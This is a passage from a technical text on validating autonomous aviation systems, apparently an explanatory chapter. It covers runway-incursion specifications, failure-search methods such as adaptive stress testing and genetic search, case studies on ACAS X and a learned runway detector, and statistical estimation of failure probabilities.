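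Under the specification, a system passes or fails on its decision, whatever the outcome. For example, an intruding 34-metre aircraft that kept moving at 15 knots would cross a 46-metre-wide runway in about 10 seconds and be clear 10 seconds before touchdown. A system that continued the approach would land safely but still fail the test. This is reasonable because nothing guaranteed at the deadline that the intruder would keep moving, and the 737 at Austin did not keep moving.

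The 16-second deadline cannot apply to an intruder that enters later than that. Testers can add a rule for late entries, with $T$ as the planned time of touchdown on a clock that starts at the beginning of the approach:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[T-20,\;T-4]}\,\big(\text{entry} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}\ \text{go-around}\big)$$

If another aircraft enters the runway between 20 and 4 seconds before touchdown, the system must command a go-around within 4 seconds. The rule excludes earlier entries because it would otherwise forbid the ordinary practice of letting one aircraft take off well ahead of another that is landing. Testers would need separate rules for the final 4 seconds and for the time after touchdown, when braking may be safer than climbing away.

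The result depends heavily on the definition of "entry". If it means crossing the runway edge, the LaGuardia approach satisfies the rule automatically, since the truck crossed the edge only after touchdown. If it means crossing the hold-short line, timing in that case starts at least 5 seconds sooner, a difference longer than the 4-second allowance. The FAA's definition of an incursion includes the protected area around the runway, which supports using the hold-short line.

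### Unnecessary go-arounds

A system that always went around would satisfy both of these rules, so testers also have to count an unnecessary go-around as an error. Bansal and colleagues included a similar safeguard by requiring the aircraft to stay out of occupied space at all times and to be inside the landing zone at the end, which ruled out hovering indefinitely.

Going around also carries risks. The go-around at Austin was necessary, but the 767 flew over the 737 as the 737 was taking off, and the 737's first officer reduced his rate of climb to keep them apart. An unnecessary go-around could create a conflict where there was none.

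False alarms can also easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on one clear approach in a thousand, and one approach in a million meets a real intruder. The system would abandon about a thousand clear approaches for each one it needed to abandon. A pilot who had to confirm each go-around would probably learn to dismiss the warnings.

Testers can write the corresponding specification for runs in which the runway stays clear. Many detectors output a confidence score $c$ between 0 and 1, and the system treats the runway as occupied when the score reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the rule and its robustness value are:

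$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(c < 0.7), \qquad \rho = 0.7 - \max_{0 \le t \le T} c(t)$$

If a dark patch of repaired asphalt raises the score to 0.6 on a single image, the run passes by 0.1, but if the score reaches 0.8 on even one image, the run fails by 0.1, even if every other image scored close to zero. A system that waits for several detections in a row might ignore that one image. In that case, the rule is too strict for the system as a whole, and testers should apply it to the go-around command instead.

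Raising the threshold prevents some false alarms but makes the detector slower to detect a real intruder, or makes it miss a faint one. Changing the threshold therefore moves the robustness values of the two kinds of run in opposite directions. The usual rule for "and" takes the smaller of two robustness values, but a margin of 1 second and a margin of 0.1 in confidence are in different units, so testers have to rescale the values first or report them separately.

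### Component failures and system failures

A component failure is a wrong output from one part of the system. A system failure occurs when the aircraft as a whole violates its specification. If a detector misses the taxiing aircraft in two images and finds it in the third, the detector has failed twice, but the landing aircraft may still go around in time to avoid a system failure.

People can also fail to respond to a hazard that equipment has detected. NASA's infrared camera displayed the baggage cart, and eleven crews still missed it. At LaGuardia, red lights at the runway entrance came on to warn traffic about the approaching jet and stayed on until about the time the truck reached the runway. The truck's turret operator told investigators that he had heard a call to stop but did not know at first who it was for.

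Delay can cause a system failure even if every part gives the right answer. *AIRHILT*, by Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025), presents a simulator for testing assistants that warn pilots and controllers of conflicts. In its example, one program transcribes radio calls and a learned detector looks for aircraft, trucks and birds in camera images. A set of rules combines the results with ADS-B data and determines whether to issue a spoken warning.

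The simulator has six families of scenarios. Three are set at an airport and involve two aircraft needing the same runway, a vehicle entering the runway, or an animal entering it. The other three are set in the air and involve conflicting flight paths, emergencies, and intruders that do not broadcast their positions. The paper gives results only for runway conflicts between two aircraft, with ten runs for each type of conflict and random changes in visibility and radio noise. One conflict began when a pilot read back the wrong runway and the controller failed to notice. In another, a pilot never heard the controller cancel a take-off.

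The first warning came on average 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Transcribing the radio took 5.9 seconds, and the learned detector took about 0.4 seconds to process an image. If the conflict had begun 20 seconds before touchdown, the warning would have come with about 12 seconds left, giving a robustness value of −3.7 even without counting reaction time. Garib and colleagues had not tried to make the assistant fast, so the delay could be shortened.

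Although the detector processes images quickly, its range is short. It typically first detected traffic at about 125 metres, which an aircraft at 140 knots covers in less than 2 seconds, so a camera on the landing aircraft would be almost no help for a go-around. Garib and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated images may also differ from real ones. They chose their confidence thresholds to balance missed detections against nuisance alerts, but they give no rate for either, so readers cannot judge how good the balance is.

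Radio calls can reveal a conflict that no camera could show. At LaGuardia, the controller cleared the jet to land and then cleared the truck to cross the runway, and the jet's cockpit recorder picked up the truck's clearance. An assistant with the average delay in AIRHILT might have given a warning about 5 seconds before touchdown, while the truck was still on the taxiway.

Testers can write a specification for each level. A component specification might require the detector to report an intruder within 3 seconds after it enters the runway, and the system specification requires the go-around command at least 16 seconds before touchdown. Suppose the intruder enters 20 seconds before touchdown, the detector takes 2 seconds, and the rest of the system takes another 3. The component passes by 1 second, but the system fails by 1 second. The developers then know that they could fix the failure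 by speeding up either the detector or the rest of the system.

### The parameters of the scenario

So far the scenario has had one intruder that enters at one moment. To turn it into a family of tests, testers list everything that can vary and give each item a range. The list below draws on the events and experiments above.

| Parameter | Possible values | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Time of entry | From 60 seconds before touchdown until after it | Sets how much time the system has |
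| Place of entry | Anywhere from the threshold to the far end | A distant intruder covers fewer pixels |
| Movement | Holding short, crossing, lining up, or stopping on the runway | Determines whether a go-around is correct |
| Speed | Stationary to about 30 knots | A stationary intruder gives no motion to detect |
| Size | Baggage cart to large airliner | Sets the distance at which the intruder is recognisable |
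| Colour and lights | Dark or bright, with or without a beacon | Changes the contrast with the runway |
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk, night | Adds glare and shadows or hides the intruder's outline |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog | Limits how far the camera can see |

Some combinations make success impossible for a camera. Shortly before the near-collision at Austin, the controller reported a visibility of 1,200 feet at the touchdown end of the runway. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers that distance in about 5 seconds. A camera limited to that range would miss the 16-second deadline however good its network was. Testers should still record such a run as a system failure, because the specification applies regardless of fault. The remedy might be another sensor or a rule against using the system in fog.

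The correct response depends mostly on how the other vehicle moves. A truck waiting at the hold-short line and a truck about to cross it can look identical in a single image. Testers can run the two cases as a pair, with the same light, weather and approach, and have the truck cross the line in only one. The system passes only if it lands when the truck waits and goes around when the truck crosses.

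## How failures are searched for

One hypothetical scenario for comparing search methods uses the go-around specification with its 16-second deadline. Another aircraft enters the runway 20 seconds before the planned touchdown and stops there. The scenario varies only in where the other aircraft enters, from 0 to 2,000 metres past the threshold, and in the time of day, from 8:00 to 18:00.

Suppose also that, unknown to the testers, the system fails only if the aircraft enters between 1,400 and 1,500 metres past the threshold and between 17:10 and 17:40, when glare from the low sun hides that part of the runway. The failures take up 5% of each range, and therefore 0.25% of the space.

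### Grids and boundaries

A grid search tests every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. With steps of 200 metres and one hour, it needs 11 × 11 = 121 runs, and the system passes them all because no run falls between 17:00 and 18:00. Halving both steps raises the number of runs to 441 and exposes the failures. Each added parameter multiplies the number of runs, so eight parameters with 21 values each would need about 38 billion.

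Grids remain practical for a few parameters with a few values each. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, ran all 1,152 points of a six-parameter grid on a learned controller that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. Its developers had reported 90% success in the conditions they used for training, but only 195 of the simulated trials (16.9%) passed. The drop is partly due to changes to two of the controller's own settings, and with the best pair 56% of trials passed. Letting the car rotate further before counter-steering helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second but prevented a full turn at 6. Testers would have missed this interaction between the two settings if they had varied one at a time.

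Chandra Shekar and colleagues then used the logged results to see whether a boundary-first search could reach the same conclusions with fewer runs. It works in four stages:

1. Test the corners of the space, where every parameter is at its lowest or highest value.
2. Where two points on the same line give different results, test the point halfway between them, and repeat until the boundary lies between neighbouring grid points.
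3. Test points in the middle of the space, in case something happens there that the corners do not reveal.
4. Test all the neighbours of every point that passed.

The search repeats the second and fourth stages until they add nothing new. It needed 631 runs, 55% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 passing points. The 14 it missed were in two small, isolated regions.

This search traced small regions of success in a space where most trials failed. In the landing example almost every run passes, so the fourth stage would spread over nearly the whole grid and save little. If testers reversed the search to trace failures, it would stop after the corners and the centre, where the system passes, and would likely miss an isolated region of failure.

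### Random and evenly spread samples

Random sampling draws a new value for every parameter in every run. Each run in the example has a 0.25% chance of failing, so testers need about 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Adding parameters that do not affect the outcome does not change the number of runs needed, but it would multiply the size of a grid.

The Halton sequence spreads test points more evenly than random sampling, which tends to leave clusters and gaps. To place a run, testers write its number in base 2, reverse the digits and put them after a point, which gives a fraction of the first range. They do the same in base 3 for the second range. For run 6, the binary number 110 becomes 0.011, or 3/8, and the base-3 number 20 becomes 0.02, or 2/9. The aircraft therefore enters at 750 metres and about 10:13.

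The first Halton run to fail is number 125, at 1,484 metres and 17:25. A random sample of 125 runs would have a 27% chance of containing a failure. Some of this is luck. If the failures lay between 1,500 and 1,600 metres instead, the first would come at run 467. The even spread also weakens as parameters are added, since each one needs its own prime base. The seventh and eighth parameters use bases 17 and 19, and in those two parameters the first 16 runs lie on a straight line.

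### Cross-entropy and genetic search

Random and Halton sampling ignore the results of earlier runs. Falsification, the search for any input that makes the system violate its specification, usually uses those results to choose the next input. If one run passes with 3 seconds to spare and another with only 0.2 seconds, the search continues near the input that left 0.2 seconds.

Cross-entropy sampling searches for failures by repeatedly refitting a probability distribution. Testers draw a batch of, say, 100 runs from a broad distribution, keep the ten with the lowest robustness values, fit a new distribution to those ten and draw the next batch from it. If low sun slows the detector slightly throughout the late afternoon, the batches shift towards the late afternoon and then towards the failures. If robustness values don't fall as runs get closer to the failure region, they can't guide the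 search there. The search can also settle on conditions where the system comes close to failing but never does.

The later batches contain far more late afternoons than real service does. To correct for this, testers can weight each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability density of condition $x$ in service and $q(x)$ is its density in the batch.

Genetic search keeps a population of runs and combines those that came closest to failure. Suppose the system is slow to detect an aircraft 1,450 metres down the runway at 10:00 and another at 300 metres at 17:20. If the algorithm swaps the times of these two runs, it creates a run at 1,450 metres and 17:20, which fails. Small random changes, called mutations, add values that neither original run had.

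*GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) combined genetic search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. It tested a simulated drone that lands on a printed marker 1.5 metres wide. The drone finds the marker with a learned detector and plans its path with conventional software. The genetic search set the weather, the light, the marker's position, and the starting points and speeds of people, birds and dogs. During each landing, the reinforcement learner moved the people and animals every half second to block the view of the marker or hit the drone.

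A violation was a collision or a landing more than 1.5 metres from the marker's centre. On a map of a basketball court, with 400 tests per method, the combined search produced violations in 20.6% of tests, genetic search alone in 14.3% and random sampling in 9.4%. The combined search took 42 tests to find its first ten violations, and random sampling took 205. The paper's headline improvement of up to 18.35% is the gap in percentage points between the combined search and the weakest method, which also used reinforcement learning. That method found violations in only 2.25% of tests, so a badly suited search can do worse than random sampling.

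The combined search also needed 12 hours of training beforehand, about as long as the 400 tests took. In that time, random sampling could have run enough extra tests to find roughly as many violations on this map. But the training carries over to other maps, and two kinds of violation, collisions with moving objects and crashes of the planning software, appeared only when the trained program moved the people and animals.

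### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any landing system fails if another aircraft swerves onto the runway one second before touchdown. Testers learn little about the system from such a failure, so they also want to know which failures are likely. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full.

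The method treats the simulator as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices. The state $s$ is the full situation at one moment, including the positions of both aircraft and the internal memory of the system under test. At each step, the learner chooses a disturbance $x$, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a movement of the other aircraft. The system under test responds, and the simulator moves to the next state. The learner controls the surroundings and tries to make the landing aircraft fail, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it would control the landing aircraft.

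The search also needs an operational likelihood model, a probability distribution for how often each condition occurs in service. This gives every disturbance a likelihood $p(x \mid s)$. If the disturbances are independent from step to step, the likelihood of a whole run is the product of the likelihoods at each step. The goal is then:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

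Here $T$ is the last step and $E$ is the set of states that count as failures. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead of multiplying them, so the reward uses logarithms:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed reward for reaching a failure, often zero. The miss distance $d$ measures how far the run was from failing. In the landing example, testers could use the robustness value of a passing run as $d$.

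Suppose one sequence leads to a failure through a single event with probability 1 in 1,000, and another through three events with probability 1 in 20 each. If everything else in both runs is almost certain, their total rewards are $\ln(1/1000) \approx -6.9$ and $3\ln(1/20) \approx -9.0$. The search ranks the first sequence higher because the three milder events together have a probability of only 1 in 8,000.

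Testers have to scale the miss distance carefully. An uneventful run that passes by 1 second would score about −1 with this reward, which is better than −6.9, so the search would prefer a safe landing. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) solves this by subtracting a large constant (10,000 in its example of a pole balancing on a cart) from every run that ends without a failure. Any failure then scores higher than any pass, and the most likely failure scores highest. The reward does not depend on a failure's severity, whereas falsification usually looks for the lowest robustness value.

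### Monte Carlo tree search

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the search can try only a small fraction of them. Monte Carlo tree search decides which ones to try. It builds a tree whose root is the start of the run. Each branch is a disturbance, and each node is the situation that results. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and follow existing branches, at each node taking the one with the highest value of the formula below.
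2. **Expansion.** Try a disturbance that the tree does not yet contain at that point, and add a node for the resulting situation.
3. **Rollout.** From the new node, draw the remaining disturbances at random from the likelihood model until the run ends.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average value of every branch that the run followed.

The formula for selection is:

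$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward after choosing disturbance $x$ in situation $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node for $s$, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of those visits that chose $x$. The second term favours branches the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

Suppose the search has visited a node 100 times. It took branch A 80 times, with an average reward of −20, and branch B 20 times, with an average of −25. If $c$ is 10, A scores about −17.6 and B about −20.2, so the search takes A again. If $c$ is 100, A scores about 4 and B about 23, so it explores B.

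Disturbances such as wind speed have endless possible values, so the search could keep adding new branches without ever establishing which are good. Lee and colleagues therefore let a node add a branch only while it has fewer than $kN(s)^\alpha$ branches, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node. With $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node with 100 visits can have about 25 branches. They also save the best complete run so far, because it may have come from a random rollout that the tree does not record.

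Testers can search for failures without access to the internal state of the system under test. The search can choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to an earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Engineers optimised its decision logic against a probabilistic model of encounters, so the logic is neither hand-written rules nor a network trained on data. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes that the FAA gave them as compiled programs whose internal state was hidden.

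Each simulated encounter lasted up to 50 one-second steps. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to later ones after 3 seconds. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

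The search found such a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation, given the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, found none. The search results are not collision rates, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to a conflict and the search then tried to cause one. In the remaining encounters, a failure may have been impossible or the search may have missed it.

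In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first instruction, and the pilot then began to climb towards the other aircraft from below. In some three-aircraft encounters, the systems coordinated in pairs and all three aircraft received conflicting messages, a problem the developers were already working on. Other failures happened only when a pilot manoeuvred sharply towards another aircraft just before passing it. Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots would already have received a traffic alert that the simulator left out.

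### Comparing two systems

Differential adaptive stress testing looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. The disturbances are the same until the two systems act differently, and may then diverge. The total reward for a pair of runs is:

$$V_1 - V_2 + \sum_t \left(\log p_t^{(1)} + \log p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

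$V_1$ is the final reward for the system under test, which is $R_E$ if it failed and $-d$ if it did not, and $V_2$ is the same for the baseline. The search's reward is highest when the system under test fails and the baseline stays far from failure. Developers could compare a retrained landing network with its predecessor this way to find landing approaches that only the old version handled correctly.

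Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best pairs of runs from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 pairs and TCAS alone in 39. The 28 pairs came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so the gap is wider when counting situations instead of pairs. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, which can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

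ACAS X became the new standard in September 2018. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the journal version of the paper, that their results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X.

### Impossible turns in a flight-management system

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a program that calculates an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints and winds. The program has no learned component. They counted a failure when the turn length it calculated differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's radius and angle.

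Each of the four methods had 5,000 runs. Three generated 12 waypoints per run for a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and the fourth drew routes from a navigation database, the developers' usual source of such tests.

| Method | Runs with a failure | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 24 | Run 249 |
| Random sampling | 5 | Run 128 |
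| Route database | 0 | None |

To help the cross-entropy method find failures, Moss and colleagues started it with waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart instead of 50. It still settled in a region with few failures, and its runs were on average further from failure than random ones.

Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. In another failure, two waypoints were only 486 feet apart, and the calculated turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. The database probably contained no such pairs, which would explain why the usual tests found nothing. The search kept returning to failures it had already found and varying them slightly, so the 4,394 failures represent fewer distinct defects. Moss and colleagues did not run the faulty paths through a complete flight-management system, so they could not say how much the errors would affect a flight.

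### Gaps in the taxiway centreline

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a learned component that steers an aircraft. A camera on the wing of a simulated Cessna took one image a second, and software reduced each one to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A small neural network then estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and these estimates determined the rudder command.

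In 400 ordinary test runs with different starting positions, clouds and times of day, the aircraft was never much more than 1 metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The search then altered the images and counted a failure when the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline.

Even a small image has 128 pixels, too many for the tree search to choose a change for each one. Julian and colleagues therefore used a formal verification tool to calculate which pattern of small changes would alter the steering most. The tree search chose only the pattern's strength and which way it pushed the aircraft. The method is partly white-box because the tool needs the network's weights.

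The search found no failure when each pixel could change by at most 2.7% of the brightness range. At a limit of 2.8%, it found changes that drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. Pushing the aircraft steadily in one direction was enough to cause a failure at 4% but not at 3.5%, where the search instead turned the aircraft one way and then swung it sharply back.

The images suggested that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues checked this by repeating the search's strategy from different starting points along the taxiway, and the aircraft reached the edge only in runs where it crossed between dashes.

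Random changes to the images had no comparable effect. With the limit at 3.5%, Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random patterns at each step and used the most harmful, but the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. The failures therefore needed calculated patterns that a camera may never produce. The likelihood model was based only on the size of the largest pixel change, so it assigned a calculated pattern the same likelihood as equally strong random speckle.

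The results also show that the search does not always find the most likely failure. With the limit at 3.5% and two possible disturbances per step, it found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. When a third possible disturbance was added, the best it found was −216, although the −148 sequence was still available. Koren and colleagues note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on that of any other, but warn that the search can settle on a local optimum. The likelihood of a failure found that way is not an upper bound.

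### Repeated failures and blind spots

A search that earns a high reward from one failure may keep finding that failure instead of different ones. It helps to start from many different situations, as in the ACAS X study, and to group similar failures afterwards. Liang and colleagues instead made variety one of the goals of their genetic search, which favours runs whose settings differ from the rest of the population. The average distance between settings was 0.19 in their tests, compared with 0.13 in random ones. But this average includes tests without a violation, and two runs with very different weather may still fail for the same reason.

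A search can find only failures that its parameters can produce and its reward can detect. Lee and colleagues simulated sensors without noise, so no failure caused by sensor noise could appear. The taxiing search could change pixel brightness but could not add a skid mark or puddle to the taxiway.

One response is to use engineers' knowledge to guide the search. Formica, Lawford and Menghi (2025), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge*, describe two tools that do this for control software. ATHENA combines a score derived from the requirements with one that engineers write. For the landing system, engineers might add a score for low contrast between the other aircraft and the runway, which would guide the search even where the robustness value barely changes. HECATE lets engineers take a test they have already written and replace fixed values with ranges. A version of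 HECATE that reads requirements from tables found a failure in 85% of its benchmark problems.

Formica and colleagues also report that guided search helps most when failures are hard to find, so random sampling may be enough for an immature system that fails often. They acknowledge that the results of searches that use engineers' knowledge depend heavily on the system and on the knowledge used.

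## How likely a failure is in service

A search for failures concentrates on conditions where the system is weak, so the share of search runs that fail, such as the 18 in 100 for ACAS X, is not the failure rate in service. To get that rate, testers have to weight the failures using the operational likelihood model.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the sun shines straight into the camera in 1 of every 1,000 approaches. The landing system fails in half of those approaches and never in any other, so its true failure rate is 0.0005. If testers randomly draw 200 approaches as they would occur in service, they can expect 0.1 failures and have a 90% chance of seeing none.

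The testers could instead set up 100 of the 200 approaches with the sun in the camera. About 50 of them fail. The raw rate, 50 out of 200, is 500 times too high because the tests contain this condition 500 times as often as service does. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by averaging the results with the same $p/q$ weights as in cross-entropy sampling:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f(x_i)$$

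As before, $p$ refers to service and $q$ to the tests. The result $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it passed. A run with the sun in the camera has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weights of fifty such failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 200 runs gives 0.0005 again.

The estimate is also fairly precise. The number of failures typically varies by about 5 from one set of tests to the next, so the estimate varies by about 10%. Testers who drew approaches at random would need about 200,000 runs for the same precision.

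This works only if every condition in which the system can fail has some chance of appearing in the tests, because weighting can't account for failures in conditions that were never tested. Testers must also know $q$, which they do when they choose the mix of tests in advance. In a search where each test depends on earlier results, the probability of any given test can be hard to calculate. Testers can instead use the search's results to predict where the system fails, then weight the predictions rather than the runs.

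### Bayesian safety validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only a pass or fail result from each run. The method produces a set of failures, the most likely failure among them, and an estimate of the failure probability.

The predictions come from a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the system under test. Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at an untried point from the results at tested points and calculates how uncertain each prediction is. The influence of one point on another falls with the distance between them:

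$$k(x,x') = s^2\, e^{-|x-x'|/\ell}$$

The constant $s^2$ sets the overall scale, and $\ell$ sets how far a test result influences predictions. At a distance of $\ell$, the correlation has dropped to 37%. A further formula converts each prediction into a failure probability $\hat f(x)$, which is 0.5 everywhere before the first test and stays near 0.5 far from all the tests.

In each round, the method chooses three new tests, one by each of these rules:

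1. Uncertainty exploration picks the point with the highest value of $\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$, where $\hat\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, $t$ is the number of the round and $\alpha$ is a constant. This rule finds failure regions that nobody has come across yet.
2. Boundary refinement picks the point with the highest value of $\big(\hat f(x)(1-\hat f(x)) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)\big)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ is largest where the surrogate gives failure a probability of 0.5, so this rule sharpens the line between passing and failing.
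3. Failure region sampling draws a point at random from the regions where the surrogate predicts failure, in proportion to $p(x)$. Most of these tests land on failures that are likely in service.

The exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ makes the first two rules start with likely conditions and spread out to less likely ones later. If $\alpha$ is 1 and one condition is 100 times less likely than another, its score is divided by 100 in the first round, by 10 in the second and by only 1.6 in the tenth.

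After the last round, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two parameters and asks the surrogate for a prediction at each one. With $\hat g(x)$ equal to 1 where the predicted failure probability is at least 0.5, and 0 elsewhere, the estimate is:

$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

This takes 250,000 predictions but no further simulator runs. The grid would not work for many parameters, since even four at the same spacing would need 62.5 billion points. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for those cases.

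They first tried the method on three artificial problems with known failure probabilities. After 999 tests, its estimates were off by less than 1%. The same surrogate, fitted to 999 tests spread uniformly at random, was off by 5% to 26%. On one problem, they also switched the rules on and off, with 90 tests each time. Boundary refinement alone gave an error of 94%, because it can settle on the edge of one failure region and never find the other. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4%, close to the full method's 3.6%. But only 4% of its tests failed, compared with 30% for the full method, so it would give developers far fewer failures to study.

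### Xwing's runway detector

The real test case was a runway detector from Xwing, which was converting a cargo aircraft to fly without a pilot on board. A neural network received images from a forward-facing camera and predicted the runway's corners and a box around it. Moss and colleagues generated the images in X-Plane and varied only the angle of the glide path (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway, but not if it found the runway and misplaced the corners.

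The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, or 57%. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, about a hundred times lower. This estimate came from the surrogate's predictions on the grid, so the 571 failures affected it only through their effect on the surrogate.

The operational likelihood model explains the gap. For the angle, Moss and colleagues assumed a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Angles above 4 degrees therefore make up half of the range but only 2.3% of the assumed approaches. For the distance, they used half of a bell curve that peaks at the runway, so distances beyond 2 nautical miles also make up half of the range but only about 5% of the assumed approaches. With plain random sampling from this model, they would have expected about 6 failures in 999 runs.

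The estimate settled after a little over 400 runs, and further runs hardly changed the surrogate. The surrogate could still be wrong, and this can't be checked because nobody knows the detector's true failure probability. The estimate also applies to single images, not whole landings. The system might tolerate one missed image, but neighbouring images show nearly the same angle and distance, so the detector is likely to miss several in a row.

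### What became of the certification project

Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside the usual DO-178C procedures. Xwing funded the research and employed two of the four authors.

Xwing had just sent the FAA a certification plan for the aircraft, a propeller-driven Cessna Caravan utility plane with an automatic flight system called Superpilot. According to Axios' *One startup is a big step closer to pilotless commercial cargo flights* (2023), this was the first plan for a large uncrewed aircraft in the "standard" category, which covers ordinary passenger and cargo aeroplanes and has higher safety standards than the experimental category. Xwing called the plan the beginning of the path to approval for uncrewed commercial cargo flights.

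A year later, the air-taxi developer Joby bought the company (AIN, *Joby Aviation Acquires Autonomous Flight Pioneer Xwing*, 2024). *Joby Demonstrates Autonomous Flight in Pacific Defense Exercise* (Weitering, 2025) reports that Joby still intended to certify its own air taxi for flights with a pilot.

Xwing's technology is still flying in the converted Caravan, now called the J208. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) reports that the aircraft has completed more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours. During the tour it crossed the United States, taxiing, taking off and landing by itself while people supervised it from the ground. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that a safety pilot was on board for the 3,199 miles and never touched the controls.

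The tour announcement mentions neither FAA approval of the system nor Xwing's certification project. The estimate of 0.0058 has contributed to an application, but there is no sign that a regulator has accepted it as evidence of safety.

### How many faultless runs approval would take

A simple formula gives the most that testers can conclude from runs without a failure. Suppose $n$ independent runs, drawn as they would occur in service, all pass. If the failure probability per run were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out every value of $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

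$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if 300 approaches all succeed, the failure probability is probably below 1%. If one of the $n$ runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/$n$.

Showing that an airliner meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take the three billion faultless hours mentioned earlier. Even if Joby's 800 hours included no catastrophic failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/800, or one failure in about 270 hours. A small cargo aircraft may face a less strict limit, but Joby would need 30,000 hours without a catastrophic failure to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 hours.

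Importance sampling does not remove this burden. In the example with the sun in the camera, the other 100 runs were ordinary approaches, and all passed. By the 3/$n$ bound, ordinary approaches could still fail up to 3% of the time. If they failed once in 1,000, the system's true failure rate would be three times the estimate, and there would be a 90% chance of seeing no failure in 100 ordinary runs. If one of those runs had failed, its weight of 1.998 would have added 0.01 to the estimate, 20 times as much as all 50 failures with the sun in the camera.

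Testers can therefore use weighted tests to measure a known weakness in few runs, but they still need a great many to rule out unknown ones. The surrogate of Moss and colleagues needs fewer runs because it assumes that similar conditions give similar results. If the detector failed only in a small region between tested points, the surrogate would probably predict a pass there.

### Approving a controller after 100 landings

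*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when a learned controller has passed enough tests. Jiang and Yang applied it to twelve versions of a controller that lands a simple two-dimensional vehicle in simulation. A landing counted as safe only if both landing legs made contact and the vehicle's position, horizontal and vertical speed, and pitch angle were within limits. The required chance of a safe landing was 95%.

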